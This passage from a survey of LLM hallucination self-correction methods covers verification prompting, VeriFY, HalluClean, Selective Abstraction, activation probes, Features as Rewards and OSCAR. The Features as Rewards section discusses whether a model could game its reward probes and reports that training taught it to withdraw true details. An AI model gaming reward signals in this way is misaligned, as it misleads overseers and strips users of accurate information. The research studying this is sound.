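| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise raised precision by 15.5 points, enough to pass the search-based system PerplexityAI. The number of supported claims fell slightly, from about 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported claims fell by more than half, so the gain came from removing false claims. If the model corrected any false claims, it lost at least as many true ones elsewhere.

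Shorter answers alone do not explain the gain. Cutting biographies by another model, Llama 2 70B, to ten sentences raised precision only from 41.3% to 42.7%. The explicit comparison in factor+revise also seems to protect true claims, since its biographies kept about 1.3 more of them on average than the factored version's.

The best evidence of actual correction comes from 418 short questions with several answers each, such as "Who invented the first printing press and in what year?" The factored version raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting answers cannot raise recall, so the model must have added some right answers that were missing from its drafts.

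This difference makes sense because a separate question about the year of an invention can supply the correct year. Learning that Clinton was born in Chicago shows that she doesn't belong on the list of politicians from New York, but it doesn't supply a replacement.

### VeriFY: training the model to re-ask

The factored variants need extra prompts for every question. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, instead trained models to do the checking within a single response. Their method, VeriFY, teaches a model to write out these stages before it replies:

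1. Answer the question.
2. Write a check question and answer it.
3. Answer the original question again in light of the check.
4. Decide whether the first and second answers agree.
5. Give the first answer if they agree, and decline if they do not.

Check questions can take several forms. If a model's output gives Toronto as the capital of Canada, a check question might be "Which city is the seat of Canada's national government?" or "Toronto is the capital of which country?" Altinisik and colleagues tried nine forms and used the best four, of which simple rewording did best overall.

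The training examples came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The model being trained wrote all the answers, while the larger Gemma 3 27B wrote the check questions and judged whether the answers agreed. The researchers kept an example only if a correct first answer had stayed the same or a wrong one had changed.

Many of these examples contain false answers, and ordinary training would teach the model to repeat them. VeriFY therefore leaves the false stages out of the training loss:

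$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\;\sum_{t\in s_j}\log p_\theta(t \mid \text{all earlier text}).$$

Here $s_j$ is stage $j$, and $H_j$ is 1 if that stage contains a false answer. The model still sees the false stages as context, so it learns to respond to mistakes without learning to make them.

The table gives the percentages of TriviaQA questions that three models answered right and wrong. They declined the rest.

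| Method | Gemma 2 9B (right / wrong) | Qwen2.5 7B (right / wrong) | Llama 3.1 8B (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 / 22.0 | 67.1 / 32.2 | 79.9 / 14.8 |
| Training to decline questions it got wrong | 64.3 / 6.9 | 52.9 / 7.9 | 70.2 / 9.5 |
| Declining when samples disagree | 74.0 / 11.3 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 58.4 / 2.1 |
| VeriFY | 74.3 / 9.7 | 60.9 / 9.8 | 75.0 / 10.1 |

For Gemma 2 9B, VeriFY avoided 12.3 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 2.7 right ones, which is a good trade for most purposes. For Llama 3.1 8B, it avoided 4.7 wrong answers and lost 4.9 right ones. Comparing samples did almost as well as VeriFY on Gemma but lost many right answers on the other two models. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that small Qwen and Llama models are poor at judging whether two answers agree.

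VeriFY reduces errors only by getting the model to decline questions. One training example asks who was president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared. The model first answers Eisenhower, then correctly gives Truman in both the check and the second answer. Because the first and second answers disagree, the example ends with a statement that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, which trains the model to withhold a fact it had recovered. All eight models in the study gave fewer right answers after training.

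A model trained with VeriFY also writes its check with the first answer in view, as in the joint version of Chain-of-Verification. The check answers in the training data did not have this problem, because the model wrote them without seeing its first answer. The study does not compare VeriFY with prompting a model without this training to follow the same stages, so it is unclear how much the training adds.

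The model seems to learn something specific to its own uncertainty. When Gemma 2 9B trained on examples written by Qwen2.5 7B, it declined only 1.5% of questions. When it trained on its own examples, the benefit carried over to other datasets. On the harder HotpotQA, wrong answers fell from 46.7% to 23.7% of questions and right answers fell from 37.0% to 30.2%, but 44% of the answers it still gave were wrong.

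### Listing the suspect claims

A less demanding way to help the reviser is to tell it where the errors probably are. Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o correct biographies written by GPT-3. GPT-4o could correct a sentence, leave it alone or refuse. The table gives the results as shares of sentences.

| Guidance | Factual | Non-factual | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| List of suspect sentences | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
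| List of suspect claims | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The list of claims helped more, probably because a flagged sentence does not show which detail is wrong. Most sentences in these biographies contained errors, so a list of suspect sentences would also cover much of the text.

The experiment is weak evidence for self-correction, however, because GPT-4o could draw on knowledge that GPT-3 lacked. Sawczyn and colleagues also chose the cut-offs for both lists by F1 score on the same biographies, which probably makes both lists look better than they would on new text.

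The table has no row for the uncorrected text either. Human annotators had rated 27% of GPT-3's original sentences as accurate, and GPT-4o rated 23% as factual after unguided revision. The two figures come from different judges, but they leave it unclear whether unguided revision helped at all.

With the better list, 64% of the sentences were still judged non-factual. Some of these may have been true but missing from the Wikipedia article that GPT-4o judged them against. But the list only located suspected errors, and GPT-4o had to supply the correct details from memory. It refused only 5% of the time, so it must often have left an error in place or replaced it with another.

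### HalluClean: explaining the error before revising

*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) needs only prompts, and it gives the reviser a written explanation instead of a list. A model plans how to check an answer, carries out the plan step by step, and decides whether the answer contains a hallucination. If it does, the model uses its analysis to rewrite the answer.

Some of the tests supply a document or a conversation to check against, but the main question-answering test relies on memory. For the false answers in that test, Zhao and Zhang report the share that GPT-4o-mini no longer flagged as hallucinated after revision, and the share whose revision was close in meaning to the reference answer, as scored by an automatic measure.

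| Model and method | No longer flagged | Close to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct request | 20.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5, HalluClean | 72.5% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct request | 49.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HalluClean | 74.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct request | 62.0% | 45.5% |

With HalluClean, GPT-3.5 removed the errors from almost three-quarters of the false answers, but only about a third of those became close to the reference answer. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model built for reasoning, produced more good revisions when just asked to find and fix hallucinations. Better prompts helped the models find errors, but supplying the right answer seems to have depended more on the model.

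The first column is also a poor measure of the quality of the revisions. If half of the test answers were false, the published detection scores imply that DeepSeek-V3 with HalluClean flagged 74% of the false answers. That matches the figure in the table, so nearly every false answer it flagged counted as fixed. The same calculation implies that it flagged about 33% of the right answers, up from 8% with a direct request. Neither column counts right answers that the revision made worse.

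### Selective Abstraction: saying less about doubtful details

When the model doesn't have the right detail, it may still be able to make a true but less specific claim. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* presents Selective Abstraction, which works as follows:

1. Split the answer into claims and ask the model to rate its confidence in each.
2. For each claim below a chosen threshold, have the model write a series of vaguer versions, each of which follows from the one before.
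3. Ask the model to rate those versions too.
4. Keep the most specific version that exceeds the threshold, or delete the claim if none does.
5. Have the model combine the selected claims into a new text.

For claim 5 in the Morvik biography, the versions might be "in 1921" (0.30), "in the 1920s" (0.45), "in the early twentieth century" (0.88) and "in the twentieth century" (0.97). The second version is still false, so the method works here only if the model gives it a low score. This table shows how two thresholds might change the biography, again with invented results.

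| Claim | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Studied in Copenhagen (0.85, false) | Unchanged, false | "Studied in Scandinavia", true |
| 4. Wrote a flora of the Lofoten Islands (0.60, true) | "Wrote a flora of part of Norway", true | "Wrote about Norwegian plants", true |
| 5. Came out in 1921 (0.30, false) | "In the early twentieth century", true | "In the twentieth century", true |

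The higher threshold fixes the confident error about Copenhagen without the model having to recall Uppsala, but the reader loses correct detail about the flora.

### Measuring the lost information

The researchers measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}.$$

$E$ is the set of all things of the same kind, such as people, and $E_c$ is the subset that fits the claim. Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the original claim's information. Coverage is the total information in the revised answer divided by the total in the original.

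This measure is approximate because Wikidata's counts are incomplete. On 500 claims, the scores differed by an average of 0.135 from those based on counts an AI agent estimated with web access. The measure also ignores what the reader wants to know. If someone asks when the flora was published, a precise year matters more than an equally informative fact about Morvik's birthplace.

### How well softening works

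Raising the threshold removes information along with errors. The area under the curve of unsupported claims against coverage summarizes this tradeoff, and lower is better. For GPT-5.2's biographies, the area was 11.64 when the system deleted doubtful claims and 7.49 when it softened them, a reduction of 36%. Across five models, softening claims instead of deleting them reduced the area by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact.

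The simpler prompt, which gives the model one doubtful claim with its confidence score and has it revise the claim, did nearly as well. Selective Abstraction improved on it by only 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact, and did very slightly worse on gpt-oss-120b's biographies. Most of the benefit apparently comes from softening claims instead of deleting them, and writing an ordered series of alternatives adds much less.

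The choice of confidence signal made a larger difference. On gpt-oss-120b's biographies, verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the best score based on token probabilities. P(True) reached only 0.35, so it tended to rank false claims above true ones. The result for verbalised confidence conflicts with OpenHalDet, where it did worst or nearly worst. One possible reason is that the prompt here asked for a short explanation before each score.

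Softening cannot correct errors that stay above the confidence threshold. In one draft, gpt-oss-20b wrote that the film director George Cukor was born on 4 August 1899 and died in August 1993. At a threshold of 75 out of 100, softening changed the birth date to "in the 1890s", which is true, but left the death date ten years too late. At 98, the text kept only 18% of its information and described Cukor at the end of his life as "an older adult". About 17% of its claims were still unsupported.

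The researchers chose a threshold using a set of prompts for which they had checked the claims against Wikipedia. For each claim, they found the lowest threshold at which the selected version was true. They then set the overall threshold high enough to make the desired share of claims true. On new prompts, the error rate was usually close to the target. The method uses outside information only once, to set the threshold before the system goes into use.

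The vaguer answers were often more useful, but the benefit depended on which model wrote them. GPT-5.6 Sol compared 100 pairs of original and softened answers without knowing which was which. It preferred the softened answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. In the 20 pairs from GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models that wrote the answers, GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the original in 12 and the softened answer in 3. In many of those 12, both answers were about equally accurate and the original had more detail. Softening may therefore be least useful for the models that make the fewest errors.

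### What each method gives the reviser

| Method | What the reviser gets | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| ConFix | Confident claims from the same draft | Replace a detail |
| Chain-of-Verification | Fresh answers to separate questions | Rewrite the answer or drop claims |
| VeriFY | A fresh answer to the same question | Keep the first answer or decline |
| FactSelfCheck's correction test | A list of suspect claims | Correct, keep or refuse each sentence |
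| HalluClean | A written analysis of the error | Rewrite the answer |
| Selective Abstraction | Confidence scores and vaguer versions | Keep, soften or delete each claim |

The best choice depends on why the claim is wrong. If the model learned the year 1912 but failed to recall it in the draft, asking a fresh question may recover it. A list of doubtful claims can prompt the model to reconsider the year, but it offers no new candidate. If the model never learned the year, a fresh question will probably produce another guess. A low confidence score can still lead the model to replace the year with "the early twentieth century", which is true.

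*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* also compares several of these approaches on the same five models, including GPT-5.2. At equal coverage, the share of unsupported claims was higher with Chain-of-Verification than with Selective Abstraction, by an average of 15.6 percentage points on biographies and 20.6 on LongFact. The gap ranged from under one point to almost 40. Methods that revise the whole answer, including Chain-of-Verification, generally performed more like deleting low-confidence claims than like softening them, and some did worse than deletion.

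The comparison favours Selective Abstraction in one respect, because it is designed to retain information. Even so, a much simpler method sometimes matched it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 once to remove or generalise anything it was unsure of, the result on LongFact was within 0.04 points of Selective Abstraction at the same coverage. The gap grew to 24.8 points when they had GPT-5.2 revise its answer a second time.

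## Confidence read from the model's activations

Re-asking, flagging and softening all use text that the model writes. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether an answer is right. The best methods that read activations scored highest on the OpenHalDet benchmark, and other recent work examines whether activations also show which errors a model can fix.

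### An evaluation formed after the answer

A language model's activations at one token can't depend on anything that comes later in the text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this to find out when a model computes its verbalised confidence. They gave Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own short answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. If the model assessed the answer only when asked, its activations at the line break should have had no special influence on the rating.

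The activations at the line break had a large influence on the confidence rating. Shifting them in a "confident" direction raised the rating, but the same shift at the next token had no effect. Copying the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the high rating, even though the question and answer there stayed the same.

The researchers also blocked the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, from using particular earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break had this effect only with a very short prompt. With a longer one, the information probably reached the rating through the instructions in between.

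So the model seems to evaluate its answer as soon as the answer ends, and to reuse that evaluation when asked for a rating. The rating also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the line-break activations.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to self-correction. They distinguish a generation signal, which selects the answer, from an evaluation signal, which forms once the answer is complete. They compare the two to recall and recognition in human memory. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may come up with Sydney and then recognise that it is wrong. In the experiments, the model always wrote the most probable next token, so its token probabilities favoured whatever answer it gave. A low probability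 could indicate doubt, but the model needs a separate evaluation to prefer a different answer.

### Detecting errors and fixing them

The main experiment used 7,227 questions from TriviaQA and had three steps:

1. Gemma 3 27B gave a short answer without any reasoning and rated its confidence.
2. It saw the question and its answer again and replied "Y" or "N" when asked whether the answer was correct.
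3. It saw its verdict as well and gave a second answer.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The published significance test implies that the model corrected roughly 300 wrong answers and made roughly 40 right answers wrong.

It is less clear that the evaluation signal caused the improvement. The first answer was typically one to three tokens long, while the second often contained reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts that a model fails to recall directly. The experiment has no condition in which the model answers again with room to reason but without the signal, so it cannot separate the signal's effect from that of reasoning.

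At the verification step, the model confirmed 98% of its right answers, but it also confirmed 68% of its wrong ones. It then changed almost all the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had confirmed. In both groups, about a third of the new answers were right.

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations at the line break between its answer and the request to verify it. They compared these probes with outward signals: token probabilities, stated confidence and, for the last two rows of this table, how strongly the model favoured "Y" over "N". The figures are AUROCs for questions where the model's first answer was wrong.

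| What is being predicted | Answers | Outward signals | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model confirms its answer | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it changes its answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first row suggests that the verdict is largely determined before anyone asks for it. The last row matters most for correction, because it shows that the probe could distinguish, though only slightly, the errors that the model would fix from those it would replace with another error. Outward signals could not. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, revising only the better-scoring half of these answers would raise the success rate from about 33% to about 41%.

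The benefit of even a good probe of this kind would come from doing something else, such as declining to answer, when the model can't fix an error. The probe would not help the model fix more errors, and skipping a revision that would only replace one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged.

The probe did much better on wrong answers that the model had not written. For each of 1,929 questions, GPT-4o supplied three wrong answers, ranging from plausible to absurd, and the prompt attributed them to a "candidate". The model endorsed 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the absurd ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. When the model replaced a supplied answer, the probe predicted whether the replacement was correct with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86.

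This test is easier, however, because the model had already answered most of these questions correctly, and 83% to 89% of its replacements were right. The probe may mainly have separated questions the model could answer from those it could not. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for how often the model answered each question correctly in 20 samples, and the probe still improved predictions of the second answer's accuracy. But the other predictors alone reached an AUROC of 0.915 in that analysis, which suggests that the analysis included the many right answers that the model never changed.

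### Does the model use the evaluation?

A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. To test whether the model used the evaluation, the researchers damaged the model's activations and then repaired them one place at a time, a technique called activation patching. They measured error detection with

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers confirmed}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers confirmed}),$$

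where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A $d'$ of 0 means that the model's verdicts do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

First, they replaced the input for each answer token with an average over other answers, to remove information about what the model had answered. This cut $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring them at the line break at layer 30 raised $d'$ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring them at the next token had no effect, although a probe could predict the verdict from that token too.

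The activations at the line break are therefore enough to restore most error detection, but the model does not depend on them. When the researchers averaged out the activations at the line break in an intact run, almost nothing changed, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. Averaging out that token at layer 27 left $d'$ at 0.82, and averaging out both left it at 0.31. These experiments test only error detection, so they do not show that the model uses the weaker signal about fixable errors when it writes its second answer.

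The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,500 questions. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. When the model changed a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for outward signals. In a second task, Gemma judged whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The probe's AUROC was 0.86 on this task, but Gemma had only two other labels to choose from when it changed an answer.

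Probes trained on one task did not predict successful corrections on the other, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.48. A system would probably need a new probe and new labelled examples for each kind of question.

Taking the reading is also harder in biographies because a line break doesn't follow each claim. In these trivia prompts, a line break directly follows an answer of a few words. In the Morvik biography, the first line break would come after five claims, two of them false. A system could put each claim in its own prompt with a line break after it, but the model would then be evaluating a rewritten sentence, which these experiments did not test.

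### Truth or the model's own judgement

A probe that predicts a model's verdict at 0.958 might be detecting only that verdict. It could still appear to detect truth, because models confirm right answers more often than wrong ones. Gemma confirms 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, so a probe that exactly reproduced Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts would score an AUROC of 0.65 for correctness.

A follow-up by the same lead researcher, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), makes this concern more serious. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, each model decided whether to show its answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities showed no such gap.

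For the four models that did not reason first, Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49. In Gemma 4 31B, activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66.

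The earlier finding was that stated confidence contains more information than token probabilities. Given these results, the extra information may mostly concern whether the model will keep its answer. That would explain why stated confidence was no better than token probabilities at ranking right answers above wrong ones in the self-correction experiment (0.74 against 0.76). This objection applies less to the 0.614 for fixable errors, because the researchers trained and scored that probe on whether the second answer was right.

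Truth and self-judgement are easiest to distinguish where they conflict. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled several answers to each question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then asked each model to judge whether a given answer was correct. The results included correct answers that the model confidently judged wrong and wrong answers that it confidently judged correct. A probe that tracks truth should give the correct answers higher scores.

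Lu used a simple probe, the difference between a model's average activations after right answers and after wrong ones. Its training used no information about the model's own judgements. Lu built the probe on maths problems and tested it on questions about film actors, and also did the reverse. In both directions and for all four models, it ranked a wrong answer the model endorsed above a right answer the model rejected in 57% to 87% of pairs. In the Morvik biography, such a probe would probably rate Copenhagen highly, because the model is confident in it.

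Lu also estimated one direction in the activations for correctness, holding self-judgement fixed, and another for self-judgement, holding correctness fixed. The self-judgement direction transferred to the other subject every time, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction had AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones on these conflicting cases.

This result may not hold for every correctness probe. The test used only firm judgements, on questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and it did not measure how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. The probes were also far simpler than those a developer would train for a particular kind of text. But even within one subject, the correctness direction ranked the conflicting cases correctly in only one of eight tests, Llama 3.1 8B on maths. A high overall AUROC is therefore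 poor evidence that a probe can catch wrong answers that the model judges correct.

### Features as Rewards

The most ambitious use of probes for correction so far comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used them to train Gemma 3 12B to repair its own long answers. The questions came from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. To train the probes that detect errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to check about 5 million names, dates and other details in Gemma's answers. The finished system does no searching and works as follows:

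1. One probe finds checkable details in the text, and a second estimates the probability that each is false.
2. If that probability is at least 0.7, the software asks the model, in a separate prompt, to maintain, retract or correct the detail.
3. The model writes 32 responses. The software picks the most common of the three actions, then uses two further probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, to choose the best response of that type.
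4. The software inserts the response into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

The probes in step 3 also supplied the reward during reinforcement learning. A good correction could earn more than a good retraction, because retracting is easier. Scoring the responses with probes cost about 90 times less than the estimated cost of having Gemini check them with web search.

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The published counts show where the reduction came from.

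| Stage | False details per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original total |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model writing on after inserted responses | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After crediting the errors that the responses resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the last 13 points came from resolving errors, mostly by retraction. Per answer, the model replaced 1.2 false details with correct ones and properly retracted 1.9, but it also altered or withdrew 0.9 true details that the probe had wrongly flagged. As shares of the original number of false details, that is about 7 points from corrections and 11 from retractions, minus 5 for the true details altered or withdrawn.

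The largest part, 35 points, came from a side effect: the model made fewer false claims after the text contained a passage such as "actually, let me check that". Answers also contained slightly fewer checkable details, 59 instead of 64. Even if all the lost details had been false, they would explain only a little over half of the 8 false details that disappeared between the first and third rows. Some of the others may have become too vague for Gemini to settle, and such details do not count as false.

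Much of this side effect occurs without training. When the original model ran with the same detection probes and inserted a single response to each flagged detail, hallucinations fell by 31%. About 26 points of that drop came from the model writing more carefully after the insertions.

Without insertion, and with one attempt per error, training raised the share of detected errors that the model corrected from 4% to 17%, and the share it properly retracted from 13% to 36%. The reward included no new facts, so the model was probably making better use of what it had already stored. But the full system still detected many more errors than it corrected. It detected 56% of the false details in its text, and of those it corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

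### Could the model have gamed the probes?

A model trained to score well on a probe may learn to produce activations that make the score misleading. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the response, so the trained model could influence the score only through its text. Illegible or overly vague responses received either no reward or a penalty, and a separate penalty discouraged large departures from the model's original behaviour.

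The results suggest that these measures worked. Gemini, using web search, judged that more errors were resolved as training went on, which would not happen if the model had learned only to get better scores from the probes. Before any insertions, the trained model's answers contained about as many checkable details as the original's (63.4 and 63.6). In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a general knowledge test. But Gemini also made the labels that trained the probes, so a mistake it makes consistently would affect both the training and the evaluation. The researchers' manual checks are the main protection against this.

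The reward gave the model nothing for maintaining a flagged detail, even a true one, so the model learned to withdraw true details that the probe had wrongly flagged. It maintained 29% to 44% of these details before training and almost none afterwards. This does limited harm while 85% of flagged details are false, but with a less accurate probe, the model would withdraw many more true claims.

Inserted responses can also disrupt an answer. When asked about the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a detail, then wrongly wrote that it had never heard of the case. In the rest of the answer, it discussed the case and retracted what it had written. About 3% of answers had similar problems.

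Lu's findings raise the question of whether these probes also follow the model's own judgement. Some evidence suggests they do better. When the untrained model wrote 256 responses to each detected error, choosing among them with the probes resolved 34% of the errors, while choosing by the model's own written ratings resolved 22%. The probes learned from millions of labels based on web search and ran on the same kind of text they were trained on. This may let them detect signs of error that the simple probes in Lu's tests could not. But they still missed 44% of the false details. Asking the model to judge those details would show how many it accepts as true.

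## False claims the model is confident about

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable, whether or not that text is true. If many documents stated that Elsa Morvik studied in Copenhagen, the model would learn the claim just as it learns a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that cannot distinguish false statements from facts will inevitably produce some false statements. In correction from memory, the same model checks the statements, so it has the same difficulty distinguishing them.

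A confident error is a false claim that gets high confidence scores because it matches what the model learned. Every internal confidence signal is misleading in this case. If the model gives the false answer "Copenhagen" a probability of 0.97 whenever it names Morvik's university, five repeated samples will all say "Copenhagen" about 86% of the time. P(True) and stated confidence will probably be high too.

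Good calibration does not prevent confident errors. Of twenty claims that a perfectly calibrated model holds at 0.90, two will be false on average.

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "delusion" as a false answer held with more than the model's average confidence in its correct answers. The model's confidence in the three true claims in the Morvik biography averages 0.82, so Copenhagen, at 0.85, would count as a delusion. When told to decline questions they could not answer, models declined less often on delusions than on ordinary hallucinations. Self-reflection did not help, and delusions were harder to override with further training than ordinary hallucinations were.

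*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly, as measured by separate tests. *HACK*, also by Simhi and colleagues, found that these errors form a consistent group rather than random noise. Asking the model a different question might still produce the right answer in such cases.

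### OSCAR: comparing different orders of writing

One attempt to measure the share of confident errors used diffusion language models. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. A filled position normally stays fixed and the model fits the remaining text around it, so a wrong early choice can produce a sentence that is consistent but false.

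A different order might lead to a different answer. Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, use this to find and revise doubtful text without extra training:

1. The model writes eight versions of the answer in parallel, each in a different random order.
2. Software measures how much the versions disagree at each position and marks the 20% of positions with the most disagreement, plus a few neighbouring tokens.
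3. The software takes the version closest to the consensus and blanks out the marked parts. The model fills them in again while the rest stays fixed.

The measure of disagreement at position $i$ is the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_v \hat p_i(v)\,\log \hat p_i(v),$$

where $\hat p_i(v)$ is the share of versions with token $v$ at that position. If six versions have "Copenhagen" and two have "Uppsala", the entropy is 0.56. If all eight have "Copenhagen", it is zero, and OSCAR has no sign that anything is wrong.

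These are the results for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. TriviaQA and HotpotQA had 500 questions each. RAGTruth tests whether a text is faithful to supplied material, so it is a weaker test of memory.

| Dataset | Hallucinations | No disagreement | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 245 | 38 (15.5%) | 57 | 5 |
| HotpotQA | 315 | 63 (20.0%) | 34 | 1 |
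| RAGTruth | 592 | 53 (9.0%) | – | – |

Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 61.4% on TriviaQA and from 37.0% to 43.6% on HotpotQA. OSCAR can also use retrieved documents, but these gains match the results Shah and colleagues report for the version without retrieval. On RAGTruth, the amount of hallucinated text fell by 41%.

This is a good result for correction from memory, especially because OSCAR damaged few right answers. The random order seems important. Refilling the doubtful parts in OSCAR's mostly random order raised the average F1 over three question sets by 6.1 points, while using the model's usual order, which starts with the tokens it is most confident about, lowered it slightly.

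Even when the versions disagreed, OSCAR fixed only 28% of the errors on TriviaQA and 13% on HotpotQA.

### Why the share varies

The figures of 9% to 20% may not apply to other models or tasks. Shah and colleagues report them only for LLaDA-8B, and random writing orders may expose more doubt than repeated samples from an ordinary model. In the small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, six of 17 errors (35%) had the support of all three further samples.

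An error counts as detectable if even one of the eight versions differs anywhere, although such a slight disagreement may not be enough to flag it in practice. On the other hand, the question-answering tests required an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words would count as an error. The versions could easily agree on such an answer, which would make confident errors look more common than they are.

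The question's format can have an even larger effect. On the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, LLaDA-8B got 14.6% of answers wrong, but its versions agreed so closely that OSCAR changed none of the wrong answers.

Confident errors may also make up a larger share of a stronger model's errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that inconsistent errors, on which a model's samples disagree, become much rarer as models grow, while consistent errors, which recur in every sample, stay as common or become more common. Suppose a small model makes 85 inconsistent errors and 15 consistent ones. If a larger model makes only 20 inconsistent errors but still makes 15 consistent ones, the consistent share rises from 15% to 43%, even though total errors fall from 100 to 35.

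All four types of detector in that study did poorly on consistent errors. Different models often make different consistent errors, so a probe that also used a second model's activations did better, but it relied on information from outside the original model.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, DeepSeek. This result fits this account. The stronger model may already have avoided the errors that are easiest to correct.

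### Stated confidence in wrong answers

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested more recent models, without search, on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten until it added that the physicist never won a Nobel Prize. In separate conversations, they asked the models yes-or-no questions about the deciding fact for each scientist, such as whether Einstein won the prize.

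The last column shows the share of each model's errors that occurred even though the model answered both of these questions correctly.

| Model | Error rate | Stated confidence when right | Stated confidence when wrong | Errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 23.9% | 72 | 62 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 6.2% | 88 | 74 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 85 | 85 | 55% |
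| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 93 | 86 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 2.5% | 97 | 76 | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 3.1% | 99 | 93 | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 11.8% | 91 | 84 | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 10.3% | 91 | 81 | 53% |

In seven of the eight settings, average stated confidence was 6 to 21 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so it was of some use in telling them apart. In the eighth, DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, the two averages were the same. But average confidence in wrong answers was at least 62 out of 100 in every setting, which suggests that a fixed threshold of 50 would miss many of them.

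Other signals also did poorly on these questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.58, and three methods that use the model's activations had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66. Hu and colleagues designed the questions so that a familiar association conflicts with the fact that decides the answer, so errors on ordinary questions may be easier to detect.

### How one error leads to others

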